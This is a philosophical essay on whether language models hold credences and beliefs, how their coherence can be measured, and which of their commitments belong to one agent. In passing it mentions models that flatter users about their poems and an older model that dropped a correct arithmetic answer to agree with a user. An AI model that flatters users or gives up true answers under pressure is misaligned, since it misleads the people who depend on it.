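Suppose that a model, when asked whether whales have hair, assents with probability 0.56, dissents with probability 0.14, and does neither with probability 0.30. Its credence that whales have hair is then 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14), or 0.8.

Answers such as "I am quite sure that whales have hair" don't count towards either total, because Hofweber and colleagues want to ask separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence. Their definition also allows incoherent credences. The same model might have a credence of 0.8 that whales have hair and 0.4 that they don't, which add up to 1.2. If the definition ruled this out, no model could violate a coherence requirement.

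To explain what is wrong with such credences, they use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Anyone who aims at the truth wants a credence near 1 in true claims and near 0 in false ones. The Brier score measures how far she is from this ideal. For each claim, take the difference between her credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), square it, and add up the results. Lower scores are better. For the two claims about whales' hair, the scores are:

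| Credence that whales have hair, and that they have none | Score if they have hair | Score if they have none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim about whales and 0.4 in its negation would score better with 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not the claim is true. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some others that obey them score better in every possible situation. She can therefore tell that she has made a mistake without knowing anything about whales. She need not adopt 0.7 and 0.3, since the evidence may support other credences. The argument doesn't apply to a model that only predicts text. If its training text is contradictory enough, such a model may have credences above one half in both a claim and its negation and be no worse at its task.

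One weakness of the formula as a measure of belief is that its result depends on how a claim is worded, whereas a credence is an attitude to the claim itself. BERT, for example, gave different answers about "a whale" and "whales". If two wordings of one question yield figures of 0.8 and 0.3, the formula gives the model two credences in the same claim, and anyone using it has to decide which wording counts or how to combine the figures.

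The formula's other weakness is its assumption that a model's answers express what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues say that it would fail for a model that could lie. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks it also fails whenever a model has some goal besides reporting the truth, such as sparing a user's feelings, because the model's token probabilities then show what it is likely to say rather than what it believes. If a chatbot tells nearly every amateur poet that her poem is good, the formula would assign it a high credence that all those poems are good.

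### Objections from the training process

Human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them think that whales are hairless, training will favour the answer "no" to the question "Do whales have hair?", and the model's false state will have done what earned the reward. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that a similar one arises for human minds, since perception may connect us only with how things appear. The comparison helps up to a point, since a child's false beliefs about whales are defective even if she learned them from mistaken parents who praised her for them. But she may one day see a whale up close and discover the mistake, while a model that had only ratings to go on would never be penalised for sharing its raters' mistakes.

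A better reply is based on what the raters were trying to do. If developers tell them to favour true answers, then rewarding a false one is a failure by the developers' own standards, just as a false sentence would be in a collection of text selected for truth. But raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, so truth is one of several standards. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, so the reward depends much less on anyone's opinion. The case that a model has beliefs may therefore be stronger for beliefs about arithmetic than about whales, and the requirement of consistency could apply to the model more strongly on some topics than on others.

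Hofweber and colleagues think that a fine-tuned model faces demands both to be truthful and to fit its pre-training text, which contradicts itself. If it gives inconsistent answers about whales, for example, the answers alone do not show whether it failed to be truthful or succeeded in fitting the text. Researchers could separate the two by pre-training a model on text they knew to be consistent, but nobody can check the usual training text for consistency. Even deciding whether a large set of formulas in simple propositional logic can all be true together is intractable, as far as anyone knows.

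In a companion study, the same group therefore trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose degree of incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track that incoherence. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as evidence that rational norms are effective in language models. But the result fits the opposite reading at least as well, because a model that merely reproduced the statistics of its text would also become less coherent as the text did.

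A competing demand doesn't cancel the requirement to be consistent. A court interpreter has to reproduce a witness's contradictions faithfully, but she would still be irrational if she believed them all. She can do her job well because she separates what she repeats from what she thinks. Whether the requirement applies to a language model depends on whether the model has beliefs or commitments of its own, separate from the text it reproduces. Training for truthfulness is supposed to provide them, but by Hofweber and colleagues' own description, the companion study does not yet show that it does.

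### Whether a model's states guide what it does

Even a state that aims at truth might not be a belief if it has the wrong effects. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein objects that token probabilities do not guide action as beliefs do. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, and leaves it at home if she likes getting wet. Her belief and her desire together make one action more attractive than another. A language model, by contrast, produces an output because the output is probable, and desire plays no part in the selection.

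We also can't simply treat the probabilities as measures of how attractive each output is, because probabilities and values combine differently. If a customer orders tea with probability 0.2 and coffee with probability 0.3, and never both, the probability that she orders one or the other is 0.5. But if tea is worth two points to her and coffee three, getting one or the other is worth between two and three points, not five.

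Goldstein admits that a network could in principle contain hidden credences and desires that steer its token probabilities. But Goldstein argues that sampling would still make the resulting choices incoherent, whereas on most theories of belief, the actions that beliefs cause are coherent on the whole. A person's beliefs can still explain her behaviour if her choices are mostly coherent and the exceptions come from noise or a few known biases. Goldstein thinks language models are different because their token probabilities explain their outputs better than beliefs do.

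This explanation covers only the last step. Nerve signals to her arm can explain why a woman picked up her umbrella, but she still did it because she believed that it would rain. We also need to explain why a model's probabilities are what they are. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that have earned high rewards, so a fine-tuned model's probabilities partly reflect how well similar outputs have served some goal, not just how text is likely to continue. That may fall short of desire, but it weakens the contrast on which the objection depends.

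Some researchers have looked for beliefs inside the network. They train a classifier to estimate, from the model's internal representation of a sentence, the probability that the sentence is true. Fleig-Goldstein cites work in which such classifiers failed to generalize to negated sentences. This is a serious fault because testing a model's consistency requires comparing its attitude to a claim with its attitude to the claim's negation. Goldstein's objection would also apply to these internal representations, even if the classifiers handled negation.

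### Belief as a hidden variable

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's states influence its choices in something like the way beliefs do. They drew on interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. One can run such a test without deciding whether interpretationism is correct.

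Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, a model had to decide whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf. In the last, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For every case, they used 3 prompts to ask how likely the event in question was and 13 to ask for a decision.

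Twelve of the decisions presented equivalent choices in three forms. For example, in one form the model had to act if the event was more than 33.3 per cent likely. In another, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one if it did not. Someone with a credence of 0.4 who wants the best expected result should act in all three. Her expected gain from the bet is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2 points.

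Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's responses to a case. They interpreted z as its degree of belief that the event had occurred or would occur. For each decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(the model acts) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x), and β is positive, so that a higher z always makes acting more likely. They estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases, they worked out z from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the others. If the responses had no common source, the predictions would fail.

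For the highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the responses. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder tested them on a form of question and a subject area they had not used to fit the equation. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success they could get from all its other responses combined.

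Weaker models were also more sensitive to the form of a question. They often needed a higher z to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet. Risk aversion could justify some of that reluctance, so it is not necessarily a contradiction. The differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder illustrated these effects.

These results supply much of what Goldstein found missing. In the best models, something that behaves like a credence and the stated payoffs together predict what the model chooses. The payoffs come from the prompt, however, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has desires of its own. A program that calculated a patient's risk and applied the stated rule would also pass the test, and few people would say it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept all their findings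 and still deny that models have beliefs.

The tests also did not cover everything that the requirement of consistency needs. The hidden number predicts choices equally well whether or not it is accurate, so its predictive success does not show whether truth is its standard of correctness. Each case also concerned a single event. Testing whether a model's beliefs about mammals, whales and hair are consistent would require measuring a separate number for each claim and comparing them.

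If interpretationism is right, a model whose choices are mostly coherent has beliefs, and its remaining contradictions are irrational. Contradictions break no rule in a model whose choices follow no pattern, because such a model has no beliefs and is arational. The same pair of conflicting answers could therefore be a rational failing in a strong chatbot but not in a weak one.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write out reasoning about a case five separate times, then sampled five probability reports after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's reports on the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The degree of belief that z measures was therefore a feature partly of the network and partly of the text in its context.

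### Whether asserting something is enough

Perhaps we don't need to find beliefs in a language model to hold it to consistency. Brandom holds in *Asserting* (2019, first published in 1983) that a speaker takes on a commitment by making an assertion. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to either one rules out entitlement to the other. A chatbot that asserted all three whale claims would lose its entitlement to them and would have to withdraw or revise at least one before anyone could properly rely on its word. This requirement would follow from its public assertions, whatever its internal states do.

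Several writers have taken this approach to language models. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that a model may refer to things successfully and still make false or unstable claims about them, so we should pay more attention to assertion, commitment and accountability. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits models well because it explains meaning by the inferences that connect sentences rather than by a relation between words and things. They find a normative element in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people treat some answers as better than others, though they admit tensions between the theory and how models work.

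Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, denies that this is enough. Following Wittgenstein and Brandom, he distinguishes acting in accordance with a rule from following it. A river keeps to its bed without following a rule about where to flow. When adults correct a child who says that whales are fish, they treat her as having made a claim that she must defend or take back, and she learns to treat herself and others this way. Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit a statistical pattern. In Sambrotta's view, even human feedback leaves the model responding only to facts about which words go together, and not to inferential norms as norms.

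On this view, a chatbot only simulates assertion. Sambrotta also rejects the idea that it asserts things on someone else's behalf, because ordinary conversations have no identifiable person or body whose assertion it would be. He rejects a comparison with young children too, since they are partly sensitive to the norms of inference and gradually become more so. He suggests that users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the text as if a responsible speaker had produced it. A chatbot that contradicts itself would then have broken no commitment, just as an actor is not bound by a promise he makes on stage.

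The distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to it is important, but it is hard to say what would show that a model follows one. Sambrotta holds that behaviour alone can never show this. Yet we have little besides behaviour to go on when we decide that a child has begun to follow norms, and we look partly at how she responds to correction. His account of training also understates the difference that feedback makes. Raters reward a model for giving answers they judge to be right, which includes taking back mistakes, and not for matching the statistics of text.

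Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to a single answer by the chatbot Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He pushed the model towards more moralised vocabulary, then stipulated an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its premises. He found that the model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. He concludes that models' explanations are tools that people use in giving reasons, and that the models are not yet unambiguous participants. One answer from one model is weak evidence, but the test addresses a relevant distinction, because if a speaker's commitments matter, giving up an old position should differ from producing a new one.

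Brandom's theory may also fail to establish the requirement even for people. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that commitment and entitlement cannot be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom claims, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. The analogy is strained in cases of inconsistency, because a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, whereas we normally think that a person who is obliged to do something is also permitted to do it. If "she is committed to the claim that whales have hair" means only that the claim follows from what she has said, we still need a reason why she ought to do anything about it.

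### Commitment as persistence

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test of commitment that does not depend on assertion or on finding beliefs inside the network. He holds that a commitment is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. Drawing on the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he argues that someone with a commitment must be ready to accept criticism when she falls short and to try to do better. So she can be committed to consistency while holding inconsistent beliefs, as long as she is prepared to deal with them.

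To make this observable, he introduces a capacity he calls meta-reflection. He assesses a system by how well it pursues a stipulated goal in a given environment, relative to its constraints. Constraints are any facts about the system that impede its performance, such as a small memory, a lack of time or a misleading instruction in a model's context. A system has a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal if it still does as well as its constraints allow when those constraints change. For example, a rule for choosing chess moves may be the best available to a program that can look five moves ahead. The program lacks this capacity if its makers enable it to look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using that rule when a better one has become available.

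Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. The capacity comes in degrees. A vegan who eats meat only when she is starving is more strongly committed than one who also eats it to avoid embarrassing a host. He counts one system as more committed than another only if the conditions under which it fails are a proper subset of those under which the other fails. We cannot use this to compare the second vegan with one who eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, since neither set of conditions includes the other.

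Fleig-Goldstein's main example from language models is arithmetic. GPT-3 correctly answered that 3 + 3 is 6, but when a user replied that it was 7, the model often apologised and agreed. GPT-4 kept its answer. Fleig-Goldstein infers that GPT-4 had a genuine though limited commitment to rational norms, because it put truth ahead of its general tendency to defer to users. He contrasts this with image generators that were asked for a room without an elephant, produced a picture of one, apologised, and then produced another.

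The arithmetic example shows less than he claims, because a model that had learned never to change its answer would also stick to 6. To test for commitment, we would have to challenge the model both when it was right and when it was wrong, and see whether it changed its answer only when it was wrong. To test for consistency, we could point out the conflict among its answers about whales, then do so again with a misleading hint or in the middle of a long conversation. The model would meet Fleig-Goldstein's condition over that range of circumstances if it kept revising sensibly, but not if it apologised and repeated the contradiction.

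His condition is also broad. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it fetched more from the bread box when it ran out and ordered some online when the box was empty. He is willing to say something similar of a stream that flows around obstacles. Nobody thinks a stream is rationally required to reach the sea, so commitment in this sense cannot be enough to create a rational requirement. He reserves responsibility for systems whose commitments are strong enough that they fail only under conditions we are prepared to excuse or forgive.

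The proposal does connect commitment with belief. Fleig-Goldstein takes up the philosopher Alan Millar's view that believing something involves a commitment to believing what it implies. On this view, if a model believed that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals, it would need to be prepared either to accept that whales have hair, as its resources allowed, or, given the wide-scope requirement, to give up one of the premises. It would not need to have drawn the conclusion already.

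On this account, the consistency required of a model depends on its goal. Fleig-Goldstein sides with those who value coherence as a means to truth, so a model with limited resources might do best to leave some contradictions unresolved, as Harman thought people should. He also treats a lasting inability to correct mistakes as a lack of competence rather than a blameworthy refusal. If a chatbot could never stop contradicting itself about whales, however often users pointed out the conflict, it would lack the commitment that could make those contradictions its own failing, and so would not be stubbornly irrational.

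## Which commitments count as one agent's own

The requirement to be consistent applies to the commitments of a single agent. If Ana believes that whales have hair and Ben believes that they have none, at least one of them is wrong, but neither is irrational just because the other disagrees. We can usually tell one human agent from another because each has a body and a life story. A language model has neither, and one network may carry on thousands of conversations at once. When two of those conversations produce conflicting answers about whales, it isn't obvious whether one agent has contradicted itself or two agents have disagreed.

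There are at least four ways to decide which commitments belong to one agent. We could count all those expressed in anything the same weights produce, or only those expressed in a single conversation. We could count those expressed by the character that developers train a model to present, such as an assistant with a name and settled values, in every conversation where that character appears. Or we could count those of a deployed agent, meaning a model together with software that stores notes from earlier work and adds them to the context of later work.

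### Why separate answers conflict

Goldstein argues that if the weights count as a single agent, inconsistency is unavoidable, however capable the model. In the simplest case, we ask a model in one conversation whether a claim A is true, and in another whether not-A is true. It answers "yes" to A with probability 0.6 and "yes" to not-A with probability 0.4, and otherwise answers "no". The answers conflict if both are "yes" or both are "no". Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so the answers conflict 48 per cent of the time.

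If a model answers "yes" to A with probability p and, independently, "yes" to not-A with probability 1 − p, the chance that it gives the same answer to both, and so conflicts with itself, is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, this is just under 2 per cent. If we ask about 100 unrelated claims and their negations, the chance of at least one conflict is about 86 per cent.

A model that always picks the likelier answer avoids this problem, because it affirms A and denies not-A every time. Goldstein shows that it will still contradict itself elsewhere. Suppose someone has seen a whale in a bay, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked if it is a humpback, 0.4 when asked if it is a grey whale, and 0.8 when asked if it is one or the other. The model then denies that the whale is a humpback, denies that it is a grey whale, and affirms that it is one or the other.

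Goldstein thinks that sampling makes a model even less coherent than always picking the likelier answer does. In this example, though, sampling produces an inconsistent set of answers about 54 per cent of the time, while always picking the likelier answer produces one every time.

The three conflicting answers are also not obviously unreasonable. Exactly two of them are right whatever species the whale is, while the best consistent set gets only 1.8 right on average. The conflicting set therefore passes Easwaran and Fitelson's accuracy test as long as the threshold for belief is below two thirds. Goldstein acknowledges that some philosophers allow people to assert whichever answer is most likely, even if the resulting answers conflict, but he puts more weight on what happens when a model has to act.

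### What the argument assumes

Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they depend on what the questions mean. The probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" must equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?", and if A and B are incompatible, their probabilities must add up to the probability of "A or B". Goldstein also assumes that the model remains uncertain, so that it spreads its probability over several answers.

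A model could avoid this by violating the first assumption. It could treat the questions about humpbacks and grey whales as basic, answer "no" to both, and then give "no" a probability near 1 when asked whether the whale is either. Goldstein leaves open whether any procedure could do this for a whole language. He also expects it to make the model worse at predicting text. If people in the training text often accept A and often accept B, they will often accept "A or B" too, but this model would predict that they almost never do.

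A model could also escape by being certain. Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme predictions and that a good predictor of varied text has to spread its probabilities.

Both replies appeal to the demands of predicting text, so they have less force against a model that developers have trained further with rewards for its answers. If such training rewards consistent answers, the reward may outweigh any resulting loss in text prediction. A model that can reliably multiply 17 by 3 also need not assign much probability to any answer but 51. Goldstein's result therefore guarantees contradictions across separate conversations only where the model is uncertain and nothing has made its answers consistent.

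### Bets and preferences

The same problem arises when a model states probabilities. Suppose it is unsure how likely each species of whale is, and divides its confidence among three hypotheses:

| Confidence in the hypothesis | Humpback | Grey whale | One or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If someone asks the model about humpbacks, its most likely answer is 30 per cent. For grey whales, it is 40 per cent. Under two of the hypotheses, which have a combined weight of 0.6, the chance of one or the other is 30 per cent, so that is the model's most likely answer about the pair. These three figures break the laws of probability, because the chance of one or the other cannot be lower than the chance for grey whales alone.

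Suppose a casino offers bets that pay $100 if a claim is true, and the model uses its figures as prices. It buys the humpback bet for $30 and the grey whale bet for $40, and sells the bet on either species for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If the whale is a humpback or a grey whale, the model wins $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If it is neither, no bet pays. The model loses $40 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person with the same uncertainty could avoid it by averaging the hypotheses, which gives prices of $21, $25 and $46.

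Preferences can become inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose a model must choose between pairs of options, and gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC (best to worst) and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. Rankings with a total probability of 0.6 put A above B, 0.6 put B above C, and 0.6 put C above A. A model that picks the likelier answer for each pair will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to the option it started with, a scheme philosophers call a money pump.

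This pattern is familiar from elections, where one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The whale answers have the same structure. In a committee of ten, four members might think the whale is a humpback, four that it is a grey whale, and two that it is neither. If they vote on each question separately, the committee will reject both species but agree that the whale is one of the two, even though every member is consistent. A network that answers each question in a fresh conversation is more like this committee than like any one member.

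*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers have shown that people can exploit language models with both Dutch books and money pumps. It also describes these failures as open to intervention, and cites a study in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. So how prone models are to these failures depends on more than the basic design that Goldstein's argument concerns.

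### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

These results depend on asking each question in a separate conversation. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are in its context, and it can take them into account. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would be the same wherever the weights are in use, from the agent of the context, which exists only in one conversation. He thinks his argument seriously challenges the first but leaves the second possible. He compares this with a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who describe a language model as a device that plays different characters in different conversations.

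The example of the whale in the bay shows how agents of the context could differ. Suppose the model denies in one conversation that the whale is a humpback, and then treats that answer as settled. The probability that it is a grey whale rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so the model affirms that it is a grey whale, and also that it is either a grey whale or a humpback. In another conversation, the user asks about grey whales first, and by the same steps the model ends up affirming that the whale is a humpback. Each conversation is consistent, and they contradict each other only because the questions came in a different order.

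Goldstein likens such a system to the resolute chooser of decision theory, who sticks to her earlier choices even when her present preferences favour something else. If she has chosen A over B and B over C, she keeps A when offered C, although she would otherwise prefer C. He leaves open whether her earlier choices gave her coherent preferences or override incoherent ones.

If the first answer was only a guess, it is a poor basis for the rest. The model in the bay example has no more evidence for a grey whale than it had at the start. It could have avoided both the contradiction and the unsupported conclusion by answering that the whale was probably not a humpback, and that a humpback and a grey whale were equally likely.

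### One world behind every conversation

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, hold a model to a standard that extends across separate conversations. They start from the set of all possible states of the world. In each state, every question has one right answer. The model's credence in an answer y to a question x is then

c(x, y) = P(Aₓ = y)

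where Aₓ is the right answer to x and P is a probability function over the possible states. All questions concern the same set of states, so all the model's credences should come from the same P, whoever asks and on whatever day. Matta and colleagues offer this as a standard for assessing models, and don't assume that any model meets it.

The fact that there is only one world does not settle which commitments belong to one agent. Ana and Ben also live in one world, so one of them must be wrong about whales, but nobody expects their credences to come from a single probability function. Matta and colleagues give each model one function because they already treat the model as one believer. The better reason to treat the model that way is that the same weights, trained on the same evidence, produce all its answers.

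The standard that Matta and colleagues set conflicts with Goldstein's result less than it seems to. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A are coherent, but if a model samples its answers to match them, two separately sampled answers will conflict 48 per cent of the time. Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities fit together in much the way Matta and colleagues require, and shows that its answers may conflict anyway. Two conflicting answers are therefore weak evidence that the credences behind them are incoherent.

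Matta and colleagues infer a model's credences from its answers by assuming that how often it gives an answer matches its confidence that the answer is right. They admit that an apparent incoherence may show only that this assumption is false. They also need to allow for the information each context gives the model. In one test, they compared a model's confidence about a two-step question with its confidence about the second step alone, after they had told it the right answer to the first. The model was less confident about the second step alone, supposedly the easier question, in 31 per cent of cases, which they count as violations.

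In some of those cases, the model may be responding as a single coherent believer would. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a film's director was born in Canada, because it has the wrong director in mind. If someone then tells it who the director was, its confidence may fall to 50 per cent because it has new information.

### Fragmented belief in people

People also give answers that vary with their situation, and we don't usually conclude that several agents share one body. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. He never acts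 as though Princeton had an impossible layout. He behaves like a person with two maps, each internally consistent, who uses one on foot and the other on the train.

Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented, so that they appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view. Fragmentation also explains why people can know something and fail to use it. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston 2022) describes an example from Elga and Rayo in which Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2h when someone asks who she is, but can't say who lives in apartment 2h. Some language models have had the same trouble. Goldstein cites a model that had learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space but could not say who the first woman in space was. The problem was much rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

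Different fragments of an agent's beliefs can guide its behavior at the same time. Stalnaker imagines a shrewd chess player who cannot put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, he plays expertly while giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games, so we need one set of beliefs to explain his moves and another to explain his advice. A chatbot could likewise write correct code and explain it wrongly in a single answer, so confining the agent to one conversation does not guarantee that it is unified.

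An agent may also do better if its beliefs are not unified. Egan argued in an earlier paper, *Seeing and believing* (2008), that a person who forms some beliefs unreliably may do well to keep them separate from the rest, so that they do less damage. For example, a philosopher who has become convinced that nothing causes anything may sensibly set that belief aside when she plays billiards. Johnston goes further and argues that people can rationally draw on two conflicting sets of beliefs in the same piece of reasoning. She discusses a smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to quit. From an outside perspective, he will probably fail, but he also has to think of himself as someone who can decide not to.

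Dividing an agent's beliefs into fragments also raises the question of where to draw the boundaries. Elga and Rayo warn that if we divide beliefs too finely, we only list what a person does instead of explaining it. A defender of chatbots could assign a separate fragment, or a separate agent, to every answer, and then no chatbot could contradict itself. Egan asks how fragmented a single agent can be. He can imagine one agent controlling a body by day and another by night, but thinks it is hard to say exactly what separates one fragmented agent from several agents.

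### Rovane's commitment to unity

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that a commitment to rational unity sets an agent's boundaries. This is a commitment to bring a set of beliefs and aims together, resolve the conflicts among them and act on the result. Biology doesn't set the boundaries, so several people can form one agent if they deliberate together in this way, and one human being can contain several agents if different parts of her life are each governed by a separate commitment of this kind. The commitment usually arises from a project that requires it.

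Suppose the ten committee members who disagree about the whale decide to write a field guide together. They can't tell readers that the animal in the photograph is neither a humpback nor a grey whale and then that it is one or the other. Before they took on this joint project, the conflicting results were only a count of ten people's opinions, but now they have to revisit their votes and agree on consistent claims.

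Rovane's view also explains why Lewis's two maps belong to one agent and Ana's and Ben's beliefs do not. Whether anything is committed to resolving the conflict matters more than how much conflict there is. Lewis wants to find his way around one town, which he can't do reliably if his maps disagree.

Anyone who carries out a plan of more than a few steps relies on her beliefs to fit together, and she can be committed to consistency even when she fails to live up to it. So few people would escape the requirement by not caring about consistency. With language models, it is harder to tell whose commitment it is. A company's wish for a consistent chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot is committed to anything, just as careful editing doesn't make an encyclopedia an agent.

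### What each boundary makes a model answerable for

If the weights count as one agent, that agent takes part in every conversation, including simultaneous ones. It would then be answerable for an inconsistency if its credence that whales have hair changed with the wording of the question. But it should not be answerable for everything it writes. *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, compares the model to a library, which can hold contradictory books without fault. The post says such a model might describe the Earth as round in the style of a school textbook and flat in the style of a flat-earther's rant.

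The comparison is weaker for a model that developers have trained to be truthful, but even then only its sincere answers should count. This boundary is most defensible if beliefs are states that training has given the function of representing the world, because those states are in the weights. But it does poorly on Rovane's test, because nothing usually collects the model's answers from different conversations and resolves conflicts among them while it is in use.

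If an agent's commitments are only those made in one conversation, a chatbot is answerable for saying in that conversation that all mammals have hair, that whales are mammals, and that whales don't have hair. It isn't answerable for contradicting one of those answers in a conversation with another user. Rovane's condition is easier to meet within one conversation, since solving a problem or planning a journey over several exchanges requires claims that fit together. But this limit is too narrow for some purposes. If a hospital's chatbot gives two nurses different doses for the same patient in separate conversations, the hospital can complain that the chatbot is unreliable or that one answer was wrong, but not that an agent has contradicted itself.

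If the agent is the trained character, its commitments include those it expresses in different conversations, but not what it writes as fiction, quotation or debating practice. Drawing the boundary there matters most for values. If an assistant refuses on principle to help one user deceive a friend and then helps another user do so, with no relevant difference between the cases, the character's commitments conflict. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, however, the assistant is one more role the model plays, and the character is no more responsible for the conflict than a fictional detective is for being left-handed in one novel and right-handed in the next, which is the novelist's mistake. To be responsible for its own inconsistencies, the character would need a commitment to consistency that shaped its answers in every conversation, and it would have to act on that commitment in each one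 without seeing its answers in the others.

Suppose stored memory determines which past commitments count as a deployed agent's own. If the agent notes on Monday that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and on Friday recommends penicillin and asserts that she has no allergies, it is answerable for that contradiction, even if its developers replaced the underlying model on Wednesday. It is not answerable for conflicts with another agent that has the same weights but a separate memory, just as one person is not answerable for another's beliefs. It also doesn't have to stand by past answers that left no trace in its notes.

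This boundary fits Rovane's view best, because work that lasts for weeks needs a unified set of commitments and the notes make it possible to maintain one. The agent also has to use its notes to find and settle conflicts, because storage alone can leave them in place for years, as when a filing cabinet holds two conflicting reports.

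## When an agent is bound to notice an inconsistency

An agent can't resolve an inconsistency it hasn't found. Three claims about whales are easy to compare, but no person or computer could check a whole lifetime of beliefs for consistency. A requirement to resolve inconsistencies therefore needs some account of how hard an agent has to look for them.

### Why complete checking is impossible

The simplest way to test whether claims can all be true is to check them against every combination of answers to the yes-or-no questions they involve. For example, someone might claim that a particular whale is a mammal, that it has hair if it is a mammal, and that it has no hair. These claims involve two questions, whether the whale is a mammal and whether it has hair, so there are four combinations to check, and none makes all three claims true. Each further independent question doubles the number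 of combinations, so n questions give 2ⁿ. Ten questions give 1,024, and twenty give over a million.

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that tests one combination of truth values in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had started at the Big Bang, it would not yet have finished testing 138 independent claims for consistency.

This calculation assumes that the computer tries every combination. Programs called SAT solvers rule out many combinations at once and often settle practical problems with thousands of yes-or-no questions. But no known program can do this quickly for every problem. Testing claims for consistency in propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check that a given combination makes every claim true. But a method that always quickly found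 such a combination, or showed that there was none, would also quickly solve many other problems for which decades of research have produced no fast method. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Claims with words such as "all" and "some" can be harder still. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every question about what follows from them.

Comparing beliefs a few at a time doesn't solve the problem either. A search through pairs would miss the whale inconsistency, because any two of the three claims are compatible. Cherniak estimates that an adult knows roughly 100,000 general facts. These form about 167 trillion groups of three, and checking them at one per second would take more than five million years.

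### What a limited agent has to do

Harman called his advice against storing trivial consequences "clutter avoidance". The advice applies only to explicit beliefs, which take up space in memory. A person can implicitly believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, and that endless similar sums are true, without storing any of them.

Harman's principle about inconsistency has limits too. Under this principle, as Feldman (1989) explains in a review of *Change in View*, people should try to avoid beliefs that they recognise as inconsistent and beliefs that are immediately inconsistent, which roughly means that the conflict is plain without intermediate steps. They don't have to search for other conflicts. Harman later wrote that, with limited resources, it is not normally rational to spend much effort checking one's beliefs for consistency.

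This limited duty to notice inconsistencies doesn't grow into an unlimited one. Harman raised a similar worry that if people should believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs, they should believe every consequence, however remote, because any proof can be broken into obvious steps. Feldman replies that this doesn't follow. Suppose that P obviously implies Q and Q obviously implies R, but P doesn't obviously imply R. Someone who believes P should believe Q, but the rule doesn't require her to believe R until she believes Q. The same reasoning applies to inconsistencies. If a conflict comes to light only after ten easy steps, someone who has taken none of them hasn't yet missed anything obvious.

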